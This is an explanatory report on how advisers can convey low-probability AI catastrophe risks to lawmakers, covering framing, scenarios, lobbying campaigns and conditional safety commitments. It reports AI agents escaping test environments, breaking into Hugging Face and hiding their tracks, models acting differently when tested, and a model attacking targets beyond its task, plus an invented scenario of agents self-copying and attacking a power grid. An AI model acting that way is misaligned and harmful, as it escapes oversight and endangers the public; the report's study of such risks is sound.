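Few people have a feel for the difference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 100,000. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with other risks such as death in a car accident, to see whether they could tell which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do so, including comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale.

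A useful comparison for an official is a risk that a government already pays to reduce, such as the one-in-10,000-year storm that Dutch sea defences are designed to withstand. Such a storm has about a 0.3% chance of occurring over 28 years, less than half the 0.73% chance that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050. The comparison doesn't justify spending as much on AI, because engineers can predict the effect of a dyke far better than anyone can predict the effect of an AI safety programme.

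A more dramatic comparison circulated in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading in some ways, but it makes a fair point about standards, since almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

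The plane comparison concerns the risk of a single flight, while Hubinger's 10% covers a decade of AI development. At 10% a flight, someone who flew every week would have a 99.6% chance of dying within a year. Airlines can also count crashes over millions of flights, whereas Axios notes that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A passenger who gets off the plane is safe and loses only a trip, but a country that stops developing AI gives up much more and may still be harmed by a system built elsewhere. The comparison therefore understates what refusal would sacrifice and overstates the protection it would give.

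The image of a plane crash can also trigger probability neglect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that this neglect often leads people to exaggerate the benefits of protective measures.

### Drawing the tail

The US National Hurricane Center's forecast maps show a storm's expected path surrounded by a cone, which marks where the storm's centre will probably go. The agency sizes the cone using its recent forecasting errors, so that the centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. In August 2004, the centre line of Hurricane Charley's cone pointed towards Tampa, Florida, but the storm turned and came ashore farther south, near Punta Gorda, which was also inside the cone. In *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) reported that many people had focused on the line and paid too little attention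 to the area around it.

A chart of AI forecasts with a bold line at the median date can lead readers to make the same mistake. The designer can shade the range and leave out the line, although officials who need one date for a plan will probably ask for it back. A chart of arrival dates also doesn't show how much harm AI could do, just as the hurricane cone shows where the storm may go but not how much damage it will do.

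Scientists usually plot the most likely amount of warming for each future year, with the tail shown only as faint shading at the edge of the chart. In *Telling the Boiling Frog What He Needs to Know* (2019), Simon Sharpe, a British official who worked on climate diplomacy, proposed making the tail the subject of the chart. He would start with an outcome that people want to avoid, such as heat too severe for humans to survive outdoors, and plot how the probability of reaching it rises over time.

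An adviser could draw this curve for AI using the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, with the death of more than a tenth of humanity as the threshold. If AI progress is rapid, the curve reaches 1% in 2030, 5% in 2050 and 10% in 2100. If progress is slow, it reaches 1% only in 2050. An official who would act at 1% can see that the slow scenario reaches that level 20 years later than the rapid one.

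The survey supplies only three points for each curve, so the designer should mark them and avoid a smooth line, which would imply more knowledge than the survey provides. A cumulative probability also can't fall, so every such chart looks alarming. In the rapid scenario, the average yearly risk after 2050 is about half what it was in the 20 years before, but the curve still climbs. These charts would also plot opinions, unlike Sharpe's climate charts, which are based on physical models.

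### A briefing paragraph rewritten

This invented paragraph contains several common faults.

> Experts warn of a serious possibility that AI will wipe out humanity, and some put the risk as high as 25%. Nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Most experts don't expect AGI until around 2050, but the danger grows every year and the government must act now.

A better version for an American official might read:

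> We recommend spending $100 million on an AI testing institute. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050 at 0.73%, and AI experts put it at 5%. Both figures are judgments, because there are no past cases to count. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill that many people by 2100. If we use the lower figure and count only American lives, the institute would be worth its cost if it removed one 25,000th of the risk. Nobody has measured how much of the risk it would remove. We would withdraw this recommendation if AI companies refused to let the institute test their systems.

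| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious possibility" | 0.73% and 5% | Kent's colleagues took the phrase to mean 20% to 80%, far above either forecast. |
| "Wipe out humanity" | Kill more than a tenth of the world's people | The forecasts are for this event. Those for extinction are lower. |
| "As high as 25%" | Both groups' medians, with a date | The highest figure alone hides the disagreement, and without a date the official can't use it. |
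| The plane | Nuclear weapons | The same forecasters judged both risks, with the same death toll and period. |
| "AGI only around 2050" | Nothing | An official who plans on a central date could read it as permission to wait. |
| "Must act now" | A price, a break-even point and a condition for withdrawing the advice | The official can check whether the measure is worth it. |

The new paragraph is longer and duller, and some officials will stop reading at 0.73%. We do not know whether it would persuade more of them than the original. The experiments behind these changes dealt with frost, floods, car accidents, climate, unemployment and military operations, and most participants were students or members of the public. Readers have some experience of most of those hazards but none of an AI catastrophe. An adviser can test the paragraph on a few colleagues by asking them to read it and then, without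 looking back, write down the event, the probability and the date. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

### Where framing becomes manipulation

Wording can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. LeClerc describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

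Anyone who states a probability has to choose a form for it. The choice becomes manipulation when the writer picks a form for the reaction it will cause and withholds the information that would correct that reaction. "Rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe five times as likely" and "rapid progress raises the chance by four percentage points" both describe the rise from 1% to 5% in the 2026 experts' forecasts for 2050. LeClerc warns that relative figures like the first can push people into precautions that aren't worth taking. A brief that gives both the 1% and the 5% lets the reader work out either comparison.

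The easiest way to mislead readers is to give the risk and the cost of reducing it over different periods. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.2% a year, and a programme to reduce it costs $100 million a year. Over 30 years, the risk is 5.8% and the cost is $3 billion. A writer can honestly compare the two annual figures or the two 30-year figures. Comparing the 30-year risk with the annual cost makes the programme look about 30 times as cost-effective as it is, although both numbers are correct.

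## What scenarios and briefings have achieved with lawmakers

Officials can learn from a clearly worded probability how likely a catastrophe is, but not how it would happen. Advisers often explain how with a scenario, a course of events described for planning rather than as a prediction. Campaigners mostly rely on meetings. Scenarios and meetings can get lawmakers to listen and sometimes to sign a statement, but there is very little evidence that either has changed a law.

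### Working through an unlikely outcome

American intelligence analysts use a technique called high-impact/low-probability analysis for events that most of their colleagues think won't happen. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual of analytic methods, describes the technique. The analyst works out how the event could happen instead of arguing about how likely it is. The table applies the technique's six steps to an invented AI case.

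| Step | AI case |
|---|---|
| Define the outcome clearly. | Before the end of 2030, AI agents that nobody can shut down cut off electricity to ten million Americans for two weeks. |
| Describe one or more plausible paths to it, as precisely as possible. | Agents that a company is testing on hacking tasks get out of the test environment, copy themselves to rented computers and break into the networks of grid operators. On another path, criminals steal the model and lose control of it. |
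| Add shocks that could start events or speed them up. | A rival's release leads the company to cut its testing short. A heatwave leaves the grid with no spare capacity. |
| Ask people with varied experience to think of others. | Grid engineers, a cloud provider's security staff and someone who has managed a large blackout. |
| List signs that events are moving along each path. | Agents leave a test environment. Investigators find copies of a model on computers its developer doesn't control. |
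| Identify what could prevent the outcome or soften it. | Cloud providers can cut off a customer within minutes. Grid operators can run equipment by hand. A named official can order a shutdown. |

One of these signs appeared in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their confines and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a library of AI tools. Sanger and Volz report that the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks.

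How far an official should raise their estimate after an escape like July's depends on how often such escapes would happen without a blackout. Suppose the official had put the chance of the blackout at 1%, and thinks such an escape would occur in 90% of futures with the blackout and 30% of those without it. The escape is then three times as likely if the blackout is coming, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 2.9%. If the escape were almost as likely without the blackout, the estimate should hardly move. An analyst who lists warning signs should therefore look for ones that would be rare without the disaster.

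Nobody knows how much the technique improves analysis. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the intelligence agencies strongly encouraged structured methods of this kind but had made little effort to find out whether they worked.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer writes in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* that building a detailed scenario also makes the event easier for the person building it to imagine, and therefore seem more probable. CIA analysts who used such methods on unlikely events usually came to take those events a little more seriously. That helps if they had dismissed the event without thinking about it, but it would also happen if their first estimate had been right.

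Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, because every detail is one more thing that has to come true. In Heuer's example, a scenario has three events, each with a 70% chance. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and a fourth event with the same chance cuts it to 24%. Many people average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so they still judge the scenario 70% likely. A very plausible extra detail raises the average, so the scenario seems more likely than before.

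The blackout has the same structure. Suppose an analyst gives each step on the first path a probability, assuming that the steps before it have happened:

- the agents get out of the test environment (80%)
- they copy themselves to outside computers (30%)
- nobody shuts them down in time (20%)
- they attack the grid (10%)
- the attack cuts off ten million people for two weeks (10%).

The product of these probabilities is 0.048%, or about one chance in 2,100. Their average is 30%, so an official who averaged them would overestimate the story's probability by a factor of about 600.

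The official could also make the opposite mistake and take 0.048% as the chance of the blackout, when it is the chance of only one path to it. Twenty mutually exclusive paths of the same probability would add up to nearly 1%. Showing that one step in a scenario is far-fetched lowers the estimated probability of that path but not of the others.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that professional forecasters also misjudge the probability of detailed stories. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes one of their tests, on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second event can't be more likely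 than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group gave systematically higher probabilities, according to *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the same research.

No analyst saw both statements, so it isn't clear which group was further from the truth. Reading about the invasion may have made an improbable crisis seem real to the second group, or reminded them of a danger the first group hadn't considered. A scenario about AI can likewise make an improbable event seem real to an official or remind them of a danger they had overlooked, and the official won't be able to tell which has happened.

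Carpenter and colleagues' remedy was to have one group write the story and another estimate its probability. An easier remedy is to ask for numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake less often when asked this way. An adviser could ask the official to picture 10,000 futures and say in how many the agents escape, in how many of those they copy themselves, and so on. With the figures above, the official would end up with about five futures.

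### *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as its systems take over the work of improving AI. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing against China and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people stays in control of the technology.

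Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027. That year was close to what Kokotajlo and his coauthors then thought most likely, but their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. AI 2027 described the mode of a wide distribution, and readers treated it as a central forecast. When the team published later dates the following winter, some news reports presented this as a retreat. The team replied that they had never been confident about 2027.

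*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own scenario, found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the claims without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. Kokotajlo's April 2026 median forecast for an automated coder, a similar milestone, was mid-2028.

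The grades are self-assigned and cover only the first few months of the story, so they are less informative than they look. Progress in 2025 is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but it provides little evidence about whether either ending would follow.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. His government nonetheless took what Sanger and Volz call the lightest possible approach to AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think the scenario won media attention, but that this did not automatically lead the public to act. They suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story built on it feels unrealistic. This is a guess based on general psychology, since they did not test readers of *AI 2027*.

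### An experiment on American state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories interest lawmakers more than facts do. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either an ethical or an economic issue. The researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links to further material.

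Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the comparison email, and stories increased it by 34%. If the three groups were the same size and one office in ten responded to the comparison email, about 311 offices would have responded to expert information and 326 to stories. Luck could easily produce a difference of 15 offices.

The ethical and economic versions did equally well. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), by the same researchers, adds that this was true regardless of the legislator's party. More professionally run legislatures responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy. These results give advisers some reason to doubt that a conservative office will care only about competition with China, or that a busy one will ignore anything technical.

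Random assignment makes this experiment the strongest evidence on how to approach lawmakers about AI, but it measured only interest, and someone who clicks on a link may still oppose the policy. Schiff and Schiff ran it in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when most offices had probably heard much less about AI. Their two frames were ethics and the economy, so the results can't show how a legislator would respond to a story about extinction.

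### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, asks lawmakers for 45 minutes of their time and then for a signature. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes the method in detail. She met more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, split roughly evenly between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 80% and 85% of them knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. A typical MP has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents, so nobody in the office has time to study the subject.

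García Martínez reached many of the politicians by writing to them without an introduction and following up until they answered. She advises against opening a meeting with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and an unknown campaigner doesn't have the standing to convince them. She starts with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing that risk a global priority. Then she hands over the list of signatories so that the claim doesn't depend on her own authority.

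She explains the danger only after that, in plain terms that a politician could repeat to a colleague. If someone says that company bosses are exaggerating to attract investors, she points to scientists who have no such interest and to employees who gave up large sums to speak. She also looks for unstated assumptions. One parliamentarian told her team that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, and she suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. She ends the meeting by asking the politician to support the campaign's public statement.

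By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had agreed. A year later there were 125 signatories, according to lgonza and a co-author, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. That is about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians. The 48.5% signing rate excludes existing supporters and anyone who signed without a meeting. It may not count the same people as the earlier rate, so the rise from a third to about half doesn't prove that the briefings improved.

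The signatories endorsed less than the campaign's aims might suggest. They signed a statement that experts have called the risk of extinction a priority and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement includes no probability, so a politician who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% could sign it as honestly as one who thinks it is 25%. The campaign shows that many lawmakers will support regulation when respected people describe a danger, but not that they can be persuaded to accept or act on a particular probability.

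ControlAI recruited parliamentarians quickly by the standards of other campaigns. lgonza and a co-author compare it with Zero Hour, a climate group that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI won over 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year, with around three staff doing the briefings. It compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which gathered 412 MPs' signatures and helped to produce the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. The Big Ask had at least 120 staff and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

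The signatures ControlAI gathered have led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would give ministers emergency powers over AI systems. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it in March 2026, but the Commons had not considered it by May. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, also credits the group with prompting hearings in the Canadian parliament, and says that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

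Almost all of these figures come from ControlAI or from evaluators with ties to it. The campaign also had no control group of similar politicians whom it deliberately didn't brief. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI, so few of the 125 would probably have signed one unprompted. The lack of a control group may therefore not matter much for judging whether the campaign produced the signatures. It matters more for explaining why the politicians signed, since the list of names, the time spent with a polite expert or the request itself could each have been the main reason.

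A randomised test of briefings is practical. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending bills. He told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that he had briefed roughly 75 legislators in a southern state on bills from a set of 16. ControlAI could randomly choose half of the politicians who accept a meeting to brief straight away, brief the rest six months later, and compare what the two groups say and how they vote in between.

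### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The test was meant to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition.

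Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They add that concern about loss of control has held steady at about 60% in various polls, while AI still ranks low when people list the problems that matter most to them.

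The test ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. It also recorded respondents' survey choices, not whether they later signed anything. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks. But people worried about jobs might demand laws about jobs, and a limit on chatbots for children would do nothing about an AI system that escapes control.

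These results are compatible with ControlAI's because the audiences differ. A survey respondent considers a message for a few seconds, while a parliamentarian who has agreed to a meeting considers it for 45 minutes and has a professional reason to care about national security. In her meetings, García Martínez also cites a poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. A politician can use that figure without discussing extinction with voters.

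### September 2026

By September 2026, hearings and meetings about AI had produced alarmed statements from American lawmakers but little else. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, Representative Dusty Johnson said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a meeting in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked a panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min. Several members at that meeting were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

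After the July attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,300 computer scientists called on the industry to slow down and on the government to step in. The reaction in Congress was still limited.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, backed him and estimated the risk at more than 10%. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

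Within three days of the warnings, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). They disagreed on what to do, with proposals that included an off switch for AI systems, a ban on superintelligence, a special session and a new select committee. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) shows that the concern crossed party lines, as Republican senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks".

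President Trump dismissed the warnings on 10 September, and Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the November elections, and its Speaker planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

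On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board as its main terms. None of these terms is legally binding. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

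The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the warnings may not have prompted it. By then the heads of the leading companies had asked for a slower pace themselves, and self-regulation is less of a burden on them than a law would be. The accord may equally have been a way to head off legislation.

### The number, the messenger or the incidents

Hubinger's 10% probably didn't cause the reaction by itself, because larger figures had been public for years. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, Musk's figure of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". None of these drew a comparable reaction in Congress. Coxon's line that started the alarm contained no probability. The number may still have helped because it was short and easy for journalists and politicians to repeat.

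Who gave the warnings explains more. Coxon lost money by speaking, and Hubinger seemed to be contradicting his employer's commercial interest, whereas a chief executive who warns about AI may be advertising its power. García Martínez had found the same kind of testimony useful with British politicians a year earlier. Yet employees of AI companies had resigned with public warnings before, and Congress had not reacted like this. Some people also took Hubinger's post for marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

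The incidents are the clearest change from earlier years. Representative Josh Gottheimer called the Hugging Face hack "a real warning sign", and lawmakers who had just read about escaped agents no longer had to imagine them. However, the hack happened in July, and many lawmakers' interest in AI was still mostly limited to data centres until Coxon's post in September. This delay suggests that the incidents alone were not enough to cause the alarm.

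Most likely, the incidents made the warning believable and the resignation got it news coverage. One episode can't establish this, especially since an election was close and a post that reaches 110 million people will attract politicians whatever its subject. An experiment like Schiff and Schiff's could separate the causes. Researchers would write eight versions of one email, one for each combination of including or omitting a probability, an insider's name and a recent incident, and send each version to about 900 of the 7,300 state offices.

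Some officials were willing to act without accepting the warning. A senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but supported a select committee on AI because it would save their staff from learning the subject. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said he didn't think AI would kill us, then urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research".

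## Choosing measures and rules that do not need agreement on the probability

Robert Atkinson could ask for AI safety funding while doubting that AI would kill anyone, because safety research may be worth having for other reasons. Likewise, officials who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and officials who put it at 25% can agree on some measures. An adviser who can't settle the probability should consider what an official would have to believe to support each measure, and begin with the measures that require the least.

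### Four kinds of request

| Request | What the official must believe | AI example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measure that is useful in any case | Ordinary cyberattacks will continue. | Stronger computer defences for hospitals and power grids | Hundreds of millions of pounds | It may do little about the worst outcomes. |
| An option that keeps later action possible | The government might one day need it. | Equipment and drills for shutting down an AI system in a data centre | Installation, staff time and regular exercises | It decays without practice, and a government could abuse it. |
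| A conditional commitment | The action would be right if the trigger occurred. | A company stops using any model that escapes from a test | Monitoring now, and perhaps billions in lost business later | Whoever made the promise may drop it. |
| A restriction now | The danger is already great enough to justify the loss. | A ten-year ban on more advanced systems | Ten years of delayed benefits | Companies abroad may carry on. |

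The British government is already paying for measures that are useful whether or not a catastrophe is likely. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists £500 million in the latest Budget for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A minister who expects no catastrophe can easily defend this spending by pointing to the recent attack on the work and pensions department, which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, thought AI tools had probably helped to carry out.

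The measures that are easiest to agree on may do the least about low-probability catastrophes. Good backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but they won't stop an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. An official who has paid for backups may also feel that the problem is solved. An adviser should therefore explain which catastrophe each requested measure would make less likely, and how.

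Decision-makers need to believe a little more in the risk to justify creating an option to act later, because the option has no value if nobody ever uses it. Its value also depends on a warning arriving in time, as the earlier comparison of acting and waiting showed.

### Testing a measure against many futures

Most planning starts with a forecast and looks for the best response to it. Robust decision-making starts with a proposed measure and looks for futures in which it fails. The analyst:

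1. lists the possible measures and says what would count as an acceptable result
2. describes many different futures without ranking them by probability
3. works out how each measure would perform in each future
4. looks for what the failures have in common
5. changes the measure to deal with them, and tests it again.

Officials can check a plan for an AI testing institute against the OECD's four scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, the institute can still find faults in the systems that hospitals buy. If progress accelerates, the institute fails unless companies let it test their models before using them internally. Officials who disagree about how likely acceleration is can still agree to secure that access by law. They need a probability only if the law would be expensive, and then only for the scenarios in which it would matter.

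Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this for governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They considered four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class they looked for scenarios that differed as much as possible, for example in whether anyone intended the harm. They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against the scenarios.

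One decision rule counted the scenarios in which a capability would help at least moderately without serious harm to others. Another counted only existential scenarios in which the capability would help and nothing could replace it. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

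This demonstrates the method but is not yet a guide to spending. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and say their ranking is tentative.

Robust decision-making still requires some judgment about probability, because somebody has to choose which futures to consider. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

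### Agreeing now on what to do later

A conditional commitment names an observable event and the action that will follow it. It should answer four questions, as in this invented example.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | In tests, an AI agent copies itself to an outside computer without instructions to do so, in at least 1% of runs. |
| What is the action? | The developer stops using the model, inside the company and out, until a corrected version passes. |
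| Who decides? | The head of a government testing institute, within three days. |
| How do they measure it? | The institute runs the test 300 times, with the developer's added safeguards switched off. |

A test with too few runs can miss a rare failure. If the agent escapes in 1% of runs, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no escape (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 runs, that chance falls to 5%. Even a thorough test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

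Sceptics and worried officials can both accept a commitment to stop a model if a trigger is met, because they expect it to cost different amounts. Suppose stopping the model would cost $5 billion. A sceptic who gives the trigger a 1% chance expects a cost of $50 million. A worried official who gives it a 40% chance expects a cost of $2 billion, but thinks the protection is worth it.

They still have to agree that stopping would be right once the trigger occurred. If a catastrophe would cost $340 trillion, as in the earlier calculation for American deaths, and stopping the model removed 1% of the risk, stopping it would be worth $5 billion only if the chance of catastrophe had risen above about 0.15%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.01% today should sign only if the trigger is at least 15 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A vague trigger, such as "signs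 of dangerous capability", can't meet that test, and officials who agreed to it would still have to argue about the probability later, during a crisis.

### How asteroid defence does it

Space agencies and astronomers already have commitments of this kind through the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group. Both groups began with UN backing and use the following thresholds.

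| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Begin preparations on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Begin planning a space mission | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across and might strike the Earth on 22 December 2032. The warning network issued a formal notice on 29 January 2025, when the chance of impact was 1.3%. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

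The two groups had agreed years before that a 1% chance was high enough to justify a warning, so nobody had to argue about it in January. It was less clear whether the asteroid met the threshold for planning a mission, since it could have been smaller or larger than 50 metres. The advisory group discussed this in early February and waited for better measurements.

The rise to 3% was a normal part of ruling the impact out. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, which includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,750 kilometres wide, so if every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If the line then shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. At 3%, astronomers should expect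 the danger to disappear 97 times out of 100, so the action at that level has to take little enough money and effort that repeating it for many false alarms is acceptable. Issuing a notice and pointing more telescopes at the asteroid easily meets this requirement.

AI policy can copy the graduated actions planned for asteroid threats, but not the use of probability to trigger them. NASA and the European Space Agency calculate impact probabilities separately and get similar answers, but a rule that took effect at "a 1% chance of AI catastrophe" would already apply according to some experts and might never apply according to others. AI triggers therefore have to be events that people with different forecasts can all recognise, such as a model escaping its test environment. There is also much less time to respond than with asteroids, since a company can test a model and release it within weeks.

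### What became of the companies' commitments

Most existing AI commitments of this kind come from the companies themselves. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to halt or withhold a system that lacks the required safeguards.

Anthropic has since withdrawn its most demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

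The race argument partly supports this change, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue when its rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety. Outsiders also can't easily check how large a lead is. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which show the public what Anthropic is doing but don't require it to stop.

A company can also pause without having promised to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer, after its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests.

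OpenAI offers a test case of a trigger that a company did acknowledge. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version said OpenAI would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further measures, including a two-week pause in some training and a delay to its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days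 later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

The threshold seems to have affected what OpenAI did. The company acted without waiting for proof of a danger it couldn't rule out, and it restricted the abilities that caused the concern. But the attack on Hugging Face in July also put it under pressure, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the pauses. OpenAI also chose the trigger, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards good enough while it had a product to sell, and the release came only 27 days after the first announcement.

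Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The results show how much depends on the filters, but they don't show that the released version is unsafe, because the filters may work. They were published on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

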